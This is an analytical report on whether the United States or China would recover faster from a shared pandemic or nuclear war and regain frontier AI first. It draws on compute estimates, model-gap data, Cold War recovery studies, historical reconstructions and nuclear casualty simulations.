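# Whether the United States or China would recover faster from a shared catastrophe and regain advanced AI first

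## The question and where the two countries start

The United States and China are far ahead of every other country in building advanced artificial intelligence, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of data from the research group Epoch AI. Both could lose that AI in a nuclear war between them or a pandemic much deadlier than COVID-19. Each country would then have to feed its survivors and restore power and industry before rebuilding its AI. The country that recovered faster might not be the first to regain advanced AI, since it might get its farms and steel mills running quickly but its data centers slowly.

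In this report, a shared catastrophe is an event that kills many people or destroys much capacity in both countries at about the same time. Recovery capacity is how fast and how fully a country can restore a given level of output after such an event. Frontier AI means AI as capable as the best models that existed just before the catastrophe, so a country that takes ten years to recover has to match the models from the year it was struck, not those an undamaged world might have built in the meantime.

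The essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* gives a reason to care which country recovers first. Its closing notes suggest that a nuclear war would set the world economy back a long way without erasing most technological progress. They also suggest that the surviving powers would be more fearful and hostile than before, with stronger incentives to rush for powerful AI and less inclination to be careful. The essay makes this argument in a few lines and does not model it. If it is right, the first country to recover would have powerful AI while a frightened rival was still rebuilding. No published study seems to address the whole question, so answering it means combining research on its parts, with a good deal of inference.

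### What AI needs, and three finish lines

AI needs specialized chips, electricity, trained models, people who can build and operate the systems, and institutions that can pay those people, guard the sites and decide who gets scarce power. Any of these can become a bottleneck input, meaning that a shortage of it stops production even when the others are plentiful. For example, a data center full of undamaged chips can't run AI if it has no electricity.

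Compute is the processing power available to train and run AI models. Chips differ in speed, so analysts measure their total compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) converts chips by their 8-bit operations per second, so 400 of Nvidia's older A100s count as about 126 H100-equivalents. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in early 2026, which drew over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice the consumption of New York City.

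A country could claim to have regained advanced AI at any of three points, and they may lie years apart.

The earliest stage of regaining advanced AI would be running existing models again. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it. Only some developers publish their weights. The biggest open-weight model as of July 2026 was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) puts its size at 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, about 35 H100s have enough memory to hold it. By a rough calculation from the worldwide power figure, they would draw a few tens of kilowatts, which a diesel generator can supply. One copy can serve only a limited number of users at once, enough for a ministry or a laboratory but not a whole economy. Outsiders already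 run such models without the developer's help. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing office, downloaded a Chinese model from a public website and ran it on their own cloud servers.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that the most capable models have consistently had private weights. Those models are American. If copies survive, along with someone who has the authority and the keys to use them, the United States regains frontier AI in the strict sense as soon as it switches them on. Unless China has stolen copies, it would restart models slightly below the frontier and have to train better ones to reach it.

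The second finish line is training a new frontier model, which takes a large cluster of chips working together for weeks or months, steady power throughout, and researchers who know how to do it. The third is making new AI chips. Until a country can do that, its stock shrinks every time a chip burns out, unless a foreign supplier is still selling replacements.

### Who has the compute

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of all AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The United States therefore leads by about seven to one. If China lost none of its chips, the United States would have to lose about 86% of its own before the two were level.

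Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put the share owned by Chinese companies lower, at just over 5% at the end of 2025. That was less than the share of any one of the top American cloud companies and about a fifth of Google's. The 10% estimate uses customs records and domestic production data to track where chips end up, while the 5% estimate uses sales, company disclosures and analysts' estimates to track who owns them. The lower figure excludes smuggled chips and the foreign data centers where Chinese firms rent computing time.

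Smuggling accounts for much of the difference. Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It used two methods. The first added up the diverted or missing chips reported in indictments and press investigations, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplied the number of gray-market vendors in China by the volume each was likely to sell. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000, which is fairly close for estimates of an illegal trade. The main weakness is the detection rate, which Epoch AI put between 10% and 80%, and there is little evidence to narrow that range.

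The median estimate would be about a third of China's total compute and 3% of the world's, comparable to what the American developer xAI had at the time. Adding it to the 5% gives China about 8%. The remaining couple of percentage points probably come from differences in date and method, and partly because customs records can include chips missing from sales records. For example, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, which Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling.

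After a catastrophe, where chips are located would matter more than who owns them. Smuggled chips in Shenzhen would work as well as legal ones, but a Chinese laboratory could not use the chips it rents in Malaysia once the cables or contracts failed. A tenth is therefore the better estimate of China's share, though the true figure could be higher or lower. It could be higher because, according to Federal Reserve (2026) staff, data on China's computing clusters are lower bounds, given limited coverage and opaque infrastructure. It could be lower because, as Epoch AI notes, Huawei is now China's leading source of AI compute when measured by rated speed, which its chips may not reach in practice. Even if China's true share were double the estimate, the United States would still have more than three times as much.

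American AI chips are also concentrated at larger sites. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Huawei's AI data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Large sites make it easier to train a frontier model, but they also make it easier for a single event to destroy the capacity to train one. Total compute grew about 2.6-fold in a year, which implies that about 60% of it is less than a year old, so most of the surviving chips would start the recovery with much of their working life left.

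### How far Chinese models trail

The gap between the models is much narrower than the gap in chips. According to Epoch AI, whose comparison runs to December 2025, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by between four and fourteen months, with an average of seven. Government tests in 2026 found similar gaps. CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April, about eight months behind the frontier. It found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

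Other reports in 2026 described the gap as almost closed. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cited a 2.7% difference between the two countries' top models, a figure from Stanford's AI Index. That figure compares test scores, and a small difference in scores can hide a long lag when the top models are already near the maximum. In CAISI's results, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 91% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, against 93% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 42% against 80%.

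Kimi K3 was better evidence of parity. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at one kind of coding, and scaling01 found that it ranked third in the world on a widely used index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It did much worse in cyberattack tests. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) had it attack a simulated company network that requires 32 steps to take over, and it reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5.

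By the end of the year the gap had widened again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months. In December the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reported that no Chinese model remained in the top ten of the Artificial Analysis index. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 points against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so the gap had grown from 4 points in January to 18. Part of the increase comes from the test now giving more weight to unpublished questions and to long, complicated tasks. But the best American score also rose by seven points in little more than a month, while the best Chinese score rose by one.

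Converting a gap in index points into months is imprecise because the frontier moves in jumps. On Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by 8 points in early 2026. Epoch AI measured this as a four-month lag, but at the long-run pace it reports, 14 points a year, the gap would be nearly seven months. A lag of six to nine months is a reasonable estimate from this evidence for late 2026. That head start is small compared with a recovery that could take years or decades, and the seven-to-one lead in chips looks like the more important American advantage, provided the chips survive.

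### Three reference catastrophes

Whether they survive depends on the disaster, so the comparison uses three fixed cases. The figures in the table are assumptions, not forecasts, and were chosen to separate the factors that recovery depends on. In each case, the catastrophe begins in late 2026 and some form of national government survives in both countries.

| | Catastrophe A: severe pandemic | Catastrophe B: US–China nuclear war | Catastrophe C: wider nuclear war and nuclear winter |
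|---|---|---|---|
| Event | A disease kills about one person in ten in each country within two years, workers as well as the old | Several hundred warheads explode on the two countries, at least a hundred on each; Russia stays out | Thousands of warheads explode on the United States, Russia, China and their allies |
| Buildings and machines | Intact | Ruined in and around the targets, intact elsewhere | Ruined in most large cities and industrial centers |
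| Harvests | Normal weather, too few hands | Some cooling, with smaller harvests but no general failure | Soot from burning cities cools the globe and cuts harvests for years |
| Foreign trade | Continues, after a steep fall in the first year | Continues in part | All but stops for several years |

Catastrophe A is a disease, whether natural or engineered, and it tests people and institutions. Every chip, power plant and model survives, and the open question is who is left to run them. Foreign chipmakers also lose workers, but they keep their factories and still want customers.

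In Catastrophe B, the United States and China are enemies and stop trading with each other. Shipping in East Asia also stops for the first few years, which cuts both off from Taiwan's chips. The United States can still trade with Canada, Mexico and Europe, and China can still trade overland with Russia and Central Asia. These remaining trade links are a guess about how neutral countries would treat two ruined and dangerous customers. A different guess would change the prospects for chips more than for food.

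In Catastrophe C, no outside customers or suppliers remain. Countries that were not bombed face the same failed harvests and keep their food at home, so the United States and China must each recover with their own resources. For the first years, the race depends on grain and fuel.

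## How economies recover from mass destruction

After any of the three catastrophes, the survivors would at first live on what was left, such as grain in silos, fuel in tanks and spare parts in warehouses. Production would have to recover before those stocks ran out. Researchers working for the US government studied this problem during the Cold War, and their framework suits a comparison of two countries.

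### Viability

In *Economic Viability After Thermonuclear War*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, Winter (1963) asked when an economy would be viable after a nuclear war, meaning that its remaining resources could support the population, keep the capital stock in repair and meet other urgent national needs. Winter accepted only permanent solutions, so a country that fed everyone for two years by wearing out its tractors would not be viable.

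A simple inequality captures the idea. Suppose the survivors need N units of goods a month, counting food, fuel and replacements for worn-out equipment. The country produces Y₁ units in the first month, Y₂ in the second and so on, and production first reaches N in month T. Until then, the initial stocks, S, have to cover the shortfall:

S ≥ (N − Y₁) + (N − Y₂) + … + (N − Yₜ₋₁), where t = T

From month T onward, production has to stay at N or above.

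A difference of less than one month's supplies can determine whether a country recovers or collapses. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two countries have the same factories and repair crews. In each, the survivors need 100 units of supplies a month, production restarts at 40, and repairs add 5 more each month. At that rate, production reaches 100 in the thirteenth month, and the shortfalls before then (60, 55, 50 and so on down to 5) add up to 390 units. A country with 390 units in store can cover them and recover. A country with 300 runs out in the seventh month, when it is producing only 70. Its people then work fewer hours, eat the seed grain, strip machines for parts and leave the cities to look for food. Production falls, which makes the next month's shortfall larger.

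Faster repairs can make up for small stocks. If the second country added 8 units a month instead of 5, its shortfalls would total 256 units, and its stock of 300 would cover them.

A country that reaches viability is still far from frontier AI. A country producing exactly N has nothing left over for new power plants or data centers, so the speed of recovery after month T depends on how far production rises above N.

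The number of survivors matters too, because N rises and falls with it. The Office of Civil Defense's *Proceedings of the Symposium on Postattack Recovery from Nuclear War* (1967) describe a computer model that calculated the largest population that surviving American farms and factories could support. In two simulated attacks set in 1975, that population was almost twice the number of survivors, because both attacks destroyed a smaller share of productive capacity than of the population. The model assumed that nobody would drive to work, that the government would build nothing new and spend nothing on the military, and that workers had already repaired light damage and reopened blocked transport routes. The presenter warned that monetary problems and other inefficiencies could keep actual production well below this technical limit.

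By the same arithmetic, a pandemic that killed one person in ten would leave about 11% more stored food per survivor. Catastrophe A would therefore threaten viability by interrupting production, not by causing a shortage of stocks or machines.

### Bottleneck inputs

The inequality lumps all goods together, as if a surplus of coal could make up for a shortage of insulin. A fixed-proportions production function drops that assumption. If each unit of output requires a₁ units of the first input, a₂ of the second and so on, and the country has x₁, x₂, … xₙ of them, then output is

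Y = min(x₁/a₁, x₂/a₂, …, xₙ/aₙ)

The scarcest input, the bottleneck, sets the level of output.

Suppose an economy has ten essential inputs, each sufficient for 100 units of output. If a disaster destroys 30% of every input, output falls to 70. If it instead destroys all of one input and leaves the other nine intact, output falls to zero, even though only a tenth of the country's capacity is gone. Recovery time likewise depends on the input that takes longest to restore. If nine inputs take a year and the tenth takes eight, full production returns after eight years.

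Real economies are less rigid than this. In an encyclopedia article for Econlib, the economist Jack Hirshleifer wrote that people use substitutes after disasters, such as tents for houses and trucks for trains. People also work longer hours and run machines harder. The 1967 modelers treated all metalworking plants as one pool because many had switched products during World War II.

Some inputs have no such slack. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on science, examined several hypothetical nuclear attacks in its 1979 report *The Effects of Nuclear War*, republished by Atomic Archive. In one, a Soviet strike on American oil refineries would leave the country with about a third of its refining capacity, and running a typical refinery harder raises its output by only 4%. Most workers and equipment elsewhere would survive, but many would be idle for lack of fuel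 or customers. The Office expected the economy to recover eventually, but restoring the fuel supply would take years. It did not consider the economy's viability to be in doubt if the Soviet Union attacked only American nuclear forces, because an attack that wasn't aimed at the economy would be much less likely to create serious bottlenecks. Recovery therefore depends on the choice of targets at least as much as on the number of warheads.

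### What happened after past disasters

Hirshleifer surveyed historical disasters for the US Air Force in 1963, when planners wanted to know what would follow a nuclear war. He later sorted disasters into two kinds. Community-wide disasters, such as floods and bombing raids, strike one place while the surrounding society keeps working. Society-wide disasters, such as famines, revolutions and total defeat in war, threaten the society itself.

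His main example of a community-wide disaster was Hamburg. Allied firebombing in July and August 1943 destroyed about half of the city's buildings and killed 40,000 people, less than 3% of those at risk. About half of the survivors left. Electricity, gas and telegraph services were adequate again within days, the central bank reopened on the seventh day, and within a few months the city had regained 80% of its former productivity. The rest of Germany was able to take in evacuees and send help.

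Russia's collapse after the 1917 revolution affected the whole society. According to the Fraser Institute's *Can Economies Recover Quickly from Disaster?* (2023), which summarizes Hirshleifer's survey, Russian industrial output in 1920 was 20.4% of its 1913 level and the harvest was 54% of the prewar average. The Bolsheviks were seizing whatever food they judged farmers didn't need, so farmers grew less. Moscow and Petrograd lost more than half of their people between 1917 and 1920, according to Hirshleifer's article. In March 1921 the government replaced the seizures with a proportional tax and legalized private trade. By 1923 industrial output had risen 75% from its 1920 level, but it was still only about 36% of its 1913 level. Some of that growth must have come from the end of the civil war rather than the new policy.

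Hirshleifer thought the exchange of food for manufactured goods was the first thing to fail in a society-wide disaster. Food becomes scarce, and the government caps its price to keep the cities calm. Farmers then sell less, people leave the cities to find food, and factories lose their workers. If the government responds by seizing crops, farmers plant less. This is the same downward spiral as in the viability example, but here policy can start it even when the country has enough land and machinery.

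This partly happened in West Germany after 1945. The occupying powers kept Hitler's price controls, although the money supply had risen more than tenfold. In July 1945 the American zone distributed only 950 calories a day per person, and in April 1947 the authorized ration was still just 1,040. City dwellers rode trains into the countryside to barter their belongings for potatoes. In June 1948 the authorities introduced a new currency, which cut the money supply by 93%, and began to lift price controls. Goods reappeared in shops at once, and short-haul rail passenger traffic fell to less than 40% of its earlier volume as the foraging trips stopped.

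The Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, credits the reforms for this. They probably deserve much of the credit for the sudden change, since goods can return to shops overnight only if someone has been holding them back. The longer boom also had other causes, including lower taxes and American aid. Japan also ended its postwar controls through reform. Hirshleifer noted that both countries were considerable economic powers again within ten years of the war.

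*Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) used data on 303 Japanese cities to test whether those that shrank the most between 1940 and 1947 grew the fastest afterward. Bombing had destroyed almost half of the buildings and about two-thirds of the productive capacity in the 66 targeted cities. The study used deaths and destroyed buildings per resident to isolate the wartime change caused by bombing. A coefficient of zero would mean that the losses were permanent, and −1 would mean that cities had fully reversed them. The estimate for 1960 was −1.05. After an adjustment for growth before the war, it was −0.76 for 1960 and −1.03 for 1965, so the typical city took between 15 and 20 years to regain its place.

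In a later study of 114 cities and eight manufacturing industries, Davis and Weinstein found that cities typically regained even the specific industries they had before the war. Hiroshima's population also returned to its earlier trend, though a little more slowly than other cities'. The bomb had destroyed the city's center but spared the outskirts. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* reports that the layout of economic activity within Hiroshima returned to its prewar pattern within five years.

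This is strong evidence that people rebuild in the same places, but weaker evidence about how fast a whole country recovers. Davis and Weinstein measured each city's share of the population, and shares can return to normal while the country stays poor. About 80% of the cities in the sample came through the bombing virtually untouched. Even in the cities with casualties, deaths averaged only 1% of the population.

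Vietnam was a harder test, because it was much poorer than Japan and American forces bombed it more heavily. In *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, Miguel and Roland (2011) compared 584 districts. Because commanders don't choose targets at random, a simple comparison could mislead, so they used each district's distance from the 17th parallel, the border that the great powers had drawn between North and South Vietnam, to predict how heavily it was bombed. They estimated that going from no bombing to average bombing raised the poverty rate in 1999 by 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% range from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 3.5. This estimate is small compared with the overall poverty rate of 41%, and the true effect may be zero. The paper's replication files include a later correction to the districts' locations and to the variable marking the former South Vietnam, so the original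 figures are best treated as approximate.

This method can't measure what the war did to Vietnam as a whole. Miguel and Roland pointed out that in 2005 income per person was $3,256 in Vietnam and $8,666 in Thailand, which had escaped the war. But the countries also differed in many other ways. Miguel and Roland found signs that extra state investment had helped the heavily bombed regions catch up.

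Recovery is not universal even at the local level. Valencia Caicedo and Riaño found in *Collateral Damage* that American bombing did lasting economic harm in Laos, where unexploded bombs still contaminate the land. According to Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, West German cities regained their populations much as Japanese cities did, but East German cities followed a different path. This suggests that recovery depends on institutions as well as damage. Socialism alone doesn't rule out recovery, however. Organski and Kugler, cited by Miguel and Roland, found that the economic effects of the two world wars tended to fade after 15 to 20 years in both capitalist and socialist countries.

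### Could complex production restart?

The Office of Technology Assessment was less confident about recovery from a large Soviet attack on American military and economic targets. It expected few desperate shortages at first, except of medicines, because far fewer people would share the remaining stocks. It thought restoring production would be much harder, because American goods pass through many intermediate stages and survivors would have to find new ways of making them without the plants they had lost. There would probably be enough equipment and scavenged material, but the Office could not say whether the surviving facilities would sustain a recovery. If production failed to catch up before stocks ran out, the country might fall to the economic level of the Middle Ages.

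The Office worried most about whether the country could stay organized. People won't leave home to work if they expect looters, and they won't work for money that buys nothing. Owners might hide their supplies for fear that the government would confiscate them, so officials wouldn't know what the country still had. The United States could even split into several regions that fought one another.

More optimistic researchers also worried about management. Speakers at the 1967 symposium expected a fairly rapid economic recovery if there were no management problems. For *Recovery from Nuclear Attack*, Greene, Stokley and Christian (1979) reviewed the research for the Federal Emergency Management Agency and consulted more than forty experts. They found no single factor that would rule out recovery and no way to prove that it would happen. They thought the main open questions concerned human behavior,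 political disorganization and management rather than physical resources.

It is less clear which economic system would organize a recovery better. The Office expected the United States to plan much of its economy, as it had in the two world wars. It noted that the Soviet Union would be adjusting an existing system of planning instead of adopting a new one. That is an advantage for a centrally directed state, but Hirshleifer's cases show that such a state can do very badly if it uses its power to seize food.

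### Why the next recovery could be slower

The main objection to drawing comfort from history is that most of these places had help. Around 240 of the Japanese cities were nearly unscathed and could supply the rest with food, materials and workers. Davis and Weinstein found that local reconstruction spending made little difference to how fast a city grew, but most food aid and industrial subsidies went to the country as a whole, so their comparison between cities couldn't detect the effect of that support. Vietnam had foreign donors and lightly bombed districts. Technology was also simpler. Carpenters could rebuild a city of wood and paper with local materials, whereas a modern factory may need a part that only one foreign company makes.

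The objection is weakest in Catastrophe A, where buildings and machines are intact and trade resumes. In Catastrophe B, each country would still have undamaged regions and some trading partners, so the German and Japanese recoveries are a reasonable guide to rebuilding homes and basic industry. They are a much weaker guide to rebuilding advanced electronics.

Catastrophe C would bring several years of poor harvests and no outside help, so Russia after 1917 is probably a closer parallel than Japan after 1945. The American studies offer little guidance here because they predate the 1980s research on nuclear winter. In *Economic Recovery*, Hirshleifer (1965) concluded that history gives no reason for pessimism about ultimate recovery. He may be right even about Catastrophe C, but a race between two countries depends on how long recovery takes.

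To compare the United States and China, the theory and the historical record suggest asking these questions about each:

- How many months of food, fuel and medicine would the survivors have, and could they move those stocks to where people need them?
- How soon could production meet the survivors' needs and replace worn-out equipment, and how much would then be left for rebuilding?
- Which essential input would take the longest to restore, and could engineers find a substitute?
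- If the country couldn't make that input itself, would anyone abroad be able and willing to sell it?
- Could the government keep order and a usable currency, and get farmers to sell food to the cities without resorting to force?

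## Nuclear damage and civil defense

In Catastrophes B and C, each country's losses from the attack itself would depend on how many warheads arrived, where they exploded and how many people had shelter from the radiation that followed.

### The arsenals

The most widely used public estimates come from the Federation of American Scientists, whose researchers work from satellite images, budgets and official statements. The running tally that Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) keep in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* gives these figures for 2026:

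| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads available to the military | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| On long-range missiles or at bomber bases | 1,670 | 1,796 | 34 |

China keeps nearly all of its warheads in storage, away from the missiles that would carry them. According to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), the Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 600s through 2024 and expects it to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the Pentagon also thought production had slowed. The Federation of American Scientists' estimate of 600 is close to the Pentagon's figure, but provides only limited confirmation of it. The Federation's researchers could reach 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to newly built silos, and they have seen no widespread loading of missiles there.

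Fewer of these warheads could reach the United States. China has about 475 launchers for missiles that can reach the American mainland. Perhaps 300 of the launchers have missiles, which could deliver over 400 warheads. An American first strike might destroy many of those warheads on the ground. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, argues that fear of such a strike, along with American missile defenses, led China to expand its arsenal from about 290 warheads in 2019. But a nuclear war would probably follow a crisis, which would give China time to arm its missiles, and Kristensen and colleagues think no attacker could destroy every launcher hidden in China's mountain tunnels. Catastrophe B requires at least a hundred warheads to explode on the United States, or about a quarter of China's long-range warheads.

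### Attacks on weapons and attacks on cities

Military planners distinguish attacks on an enemy's weapons, called counterforce, from attacks on its cities and industry, called countervalue. To destroy a hardened silo, an attacker has to explode a warhead at ground level. The fireball mixes with soil and produces fallout, radioactive dust that falls over the next day or so, mostly downwind. An attacker gets the widest blast against a city by exploding the warhead high in the air, which causes little local fallout.

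The area that a blast destroys grows more slowly than the warhead's yield, roughly as

A ∝ Y^(2/3)

A 4-megaton warhead produces a blast of 10 pounds per square inch, enough to wreck most buildings, out to 6.2 kilometers. A 250-kiloton warhead has a sixteenth of the yield but produces the same blast out to about 2.5 kilometers. Sixteen of the smaller warheads would therefore wreck two and a half times the area of the large one.

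In *Chinese Nuclear Forces and U.S. Nuclear War Planning*, Kristensen, Norris and McKinzie (2006) simulated an American attack on Chinese missile silos and a Chinese attack on American cities. They did the work for the Federation of American Scientists and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, using a Defense Department program that combines weapon effects with weather records and population maps. In the first simulation, American submarines fired at the 20 silos that held China's only missiles able to reach the American mainland at the time. The researchers could not find the silos on satellite images, so they chose plausible sites near Luoning, in Henan province. In the second, China fired one warhead at each of 20 large American cities. They then varied the number and size of the warheads.

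| Simulated attack | Killed | Killed or injured |
|---|---|---|
| 20 US warheads of 100 kilotons on Chinese silos | 0.46 million | 1.6 million |
| 20 US warheads of 455 kilotons on Chinese silos | 3.5 million | 11.2 million |
| 60 US warheads of 455 kilotons on silos and possible decoys | 11 million | 26.2 million |
| 20 Chinese warheads of 4 megatons above US cities | 15.8–26.1 million | about 41 million |
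| 20 Chinese warheads of 250 kilotons above US cities | 3–6 million | about 12 million |
| 100 Chinese warheads of 250 kilotons above US cities | not given | 20–30 million |

In the main versions of the two cases, each side used 20 warheads. The United States lost between 5% and 9% of its population at the time, and China lost about 0.3%. The Chinese warheads were almost nine times as powerful as the American ones, and China aimed them at people.

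These results are twenty years old, and China then had about 200 warheads in all. The last row comes closest to Catastrophe B, since China's newer missiles carry smaller warheads than the old 4-megaton ones. If a quarter to a half of the casualties died, as in the row above it, the immediate death toll would be 5 to 15 million Americans, or up to about 4% of today's population. That excludes later deaths from hunger, disease or untreated injuries.

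The figures for attacks on silos are more outdated. Since 2020 China has built 320 silos in three northern desert fields and has started 30 more in the mountains of central and eastern China. Hitting each with one warhead would take about 17 times as many warheads as the main 2006 case, but most would explode much farther from large populations, so the old death toll can't simply be multiplied by 17. Fallout could still be a danger far away, since in the simulation it created hazards more than 1,000 kilometers from the silos. The easternmost desert field, near Ordos in Inner Mongolia, is roughly 300 kilometers west of Huawei's large AI data center at Horinger, and the winds there usually blow from the west. The chips would probably survive, but the data center would be unsafe for staff for a while.

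China would still probably suffer more in a two-sided war. After using 350 warheads on silos, the United States would have about 1,300 deployed warheads left, while China would have fired or lost most of its long-range force. China has a little over a hundred cities with more than a million people, or about one for every twelve remaining American warheads. The United States might not target the cities themselves, because lawyers at its nuclear command reportedly regard deliberate attacks on civilians as unlawful. But ports, airfields, headquarters and arms factories are often in or near cities, and Kristensen and colleagues noted in 2006 that a 1997 presidential directive had widened the range of Chinese targets.

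However, the gap in deaths would probably be smaller than the gap in warheads would lead one to expect. If the United States attacked only silos while China attacked cities, the United States could lose a far larger share of its people, as it did in the simulation. China would lose the larger share only if the United States also struck targets in populated areas, which it probably would once its own cities had been hit.

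American AI would also be exposed. The 2006 study listed Memphis, which now has the Colossus 2 data center, among the medium-sized cities that China could target once it had more missiles. The data center is on the city's southern edge, so a 250-kiloton explosion over downtown would probably leave the building standing, but a Chinese planner who wanted to destroy American compute would aim at the data center itself.

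### If Russia joins, or the war stays small

Russian involvement would remove much of the American advantage. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that Russia has about 4,400 warheads, and it has deployed more than four times as many as China could deliver to the American mainland. Russia has enough warheads to attack the 450 American missile silos on the northern plains, which would spread fallout over Midwestern farms. China could not attack the silos and still have many warheads left for cities. The United States would also have to use a large part of its arsenal on Russia, leaving less for China.

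In Catastrophe C, the United States would probably suffer as badly as China and perhaps worse. The Office of Technology Assessment's 1979 study, republished by Atomic Archive, discussed the loss of a hundred million Americans in a large Soviet attack. The Soviet arsenal was much bigger than Russia's is now, so that figure is probably near the upper end for deaths from the attack itself. The Office expected more rural people than city dwellers to survive, which would leave the country short of industrial and technical skills. It also thought that even a few million people could run a reasonably modern economy under favorable conditions.

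Russia could enter the war by mistake. The shortest routes from American silos to China, and from China to the United States, cross Russia, where early-warning crews might mistake the missiles for an attack on Russia. This is one reason the 2006 researchers assumed that the United States would fire from submarines in the Pacific.

A nuclear war could also stop far short of Catastrophe B. In *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability*, Keay and Peters (2026) simulated a war over Taiwan a hundred times in each of four settings. It escalated catastrophically in 2% of runs in the basic setting and in 13.7% when the United States used nuclear weapons first. This evidence is weak, partly because a single language model played both sides, following a theory the researchers supplied. Their publisher, the Heritage Foundation, is also a conservative think tank that used the results to argue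 for more American battlefield nuclear weapons. If the fighting stayed around Taiwan and Guam, most of the two countries' people and compute would survive, and there would be no shared catastrophe to recover from.

### Where people live

About 80% of Americans live in urban areas, compared with roughly two-thirds of Chinese. In the 2020 censuses, the seven largest urban areas in each country held about 19% of Americans but only about 8% of Chinese. A small number of warheads could therefore threaten a larger share of Americans than of Chinese.

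Density, though, favors the United States. In the 2006 simulation, a bomb the size of Hiroshima's killed 175,000 to 240,000 people in New York but only 33,000 to 58,000 in spread-out Los Angeles. China's big cities consist largely of apartment blocks and are more like New York. Much of an American urban area is suburb, most of which would lie outside the zone of heavy blast from a 250-kiloton warhead over the center. If the same number of warheads hit each country, China would probably lose more people, while the United States might lose a larger fraction of its population. That difference would shrink as the number of warheads rose, because each country has a limited number of very large cities to hit.

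Around 40% of Americans live in counties on the oceans or the Great Lakes, and a similar share of Chinese people live in ten eastern provinces and province-level cities, nine of which have a coastline. But the American coasts are thousands of kilometers apart, while China has one long seaboard with dense population clusters around Beijing and Tianjin, Shanghai, and Guangzhou and Shenzhen. Those clusters also hold much of China's industry, although the government is building backup plants inland.

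### What shelter can do

Shelter helps least near the explosion. In the 2006 simulation, most people caught by the immediate effects of the attack on the silos were 10 to 20 kilometers away. About 75% of the casualties died if they were outdoors and 40% if they were in buildings. Closer to the explosion, an ordinary building can collapse on its occupants, and even people in a strong basement may die if fire uses up the air or blocks the exits.

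Shelter greatly reduces deaths from fallout. Kristensen and colleagues estimated in 2006 that 20 American warheads would cause 18 million casualties, about 12 million of them fatal, if everyone downwind of the silos stayed in the open for 48 hours. If everyone stayed inside ordinary buildings, there would be 4.7 million casualties, under 1 million of them fatal. A simple average of the two cases is about 6.5 million deaths, so the researchers' combined estimate of 3.5 million in the table may be too low.

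Two days make such a difference because fallout decays quickly. Its intensity t hours after the explosion is roughly

R(t) = R(1) × t^(−1.2)

where R(1) is the intensity after one hour. After 48 hours, about 1% is left. Where the fallout was very heavy at first, 1% can still be dangerous.

As a rule of thumb, a wooden house cuts the radiation dose to about a third of the outdoor level, the house's basement to a tenth, and the basement of a large concrete building to a hundredth or less. A dose of 600 rem over two days outdoors would kill more than half of people. In the wooden house the dose would be 200 rem, which makes many people ill and kills a few. In its basement the dose would be 60 rem, and nobody would need medical care. An ordinary basement therefore provides most of the benefit of sheltering, as long as people know to go there and stay.

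### China's civil air defense

China's state system of shelters, warning and evacuation is called civil air defense, or renfang. City residents dug many of its oldest tunnels by hand in the years after the 1969 border clashes with the Soviet Union. The modern system is based on the Civil Air Defense Law, which took effect in 1997 and requires new civilian buildings in cities to have basements that can serve as shelters in wartime. Under a national rule from 2003, a building of ten or more floors needs a shelter as large as its ground floor.

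For example, a 30-floor apartment tower with 600 square meters per floor has 18,000 square meters and, at 40 square meters per person, houses about 450 people. Its 600-square-meter shelter would give each of them roughly 1.3 square meters, enough space to wait out the worst of the fallout but not to live in for weeks. They could also reach the shelter in minutes, which matters because a missile from an American submarine near Hawaii would arrive in only about half an hour.

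Many people have no such basement. The requirement to build them does not cover villages, where about a third of the population lives, or buildings older than the law. Developers can also pay a fee instead of building a shelter when a site is unsuitable. There seems to be no national count of shelter space that outsiders can check, so the share of city dwellers with a shelter nearby is unknown.

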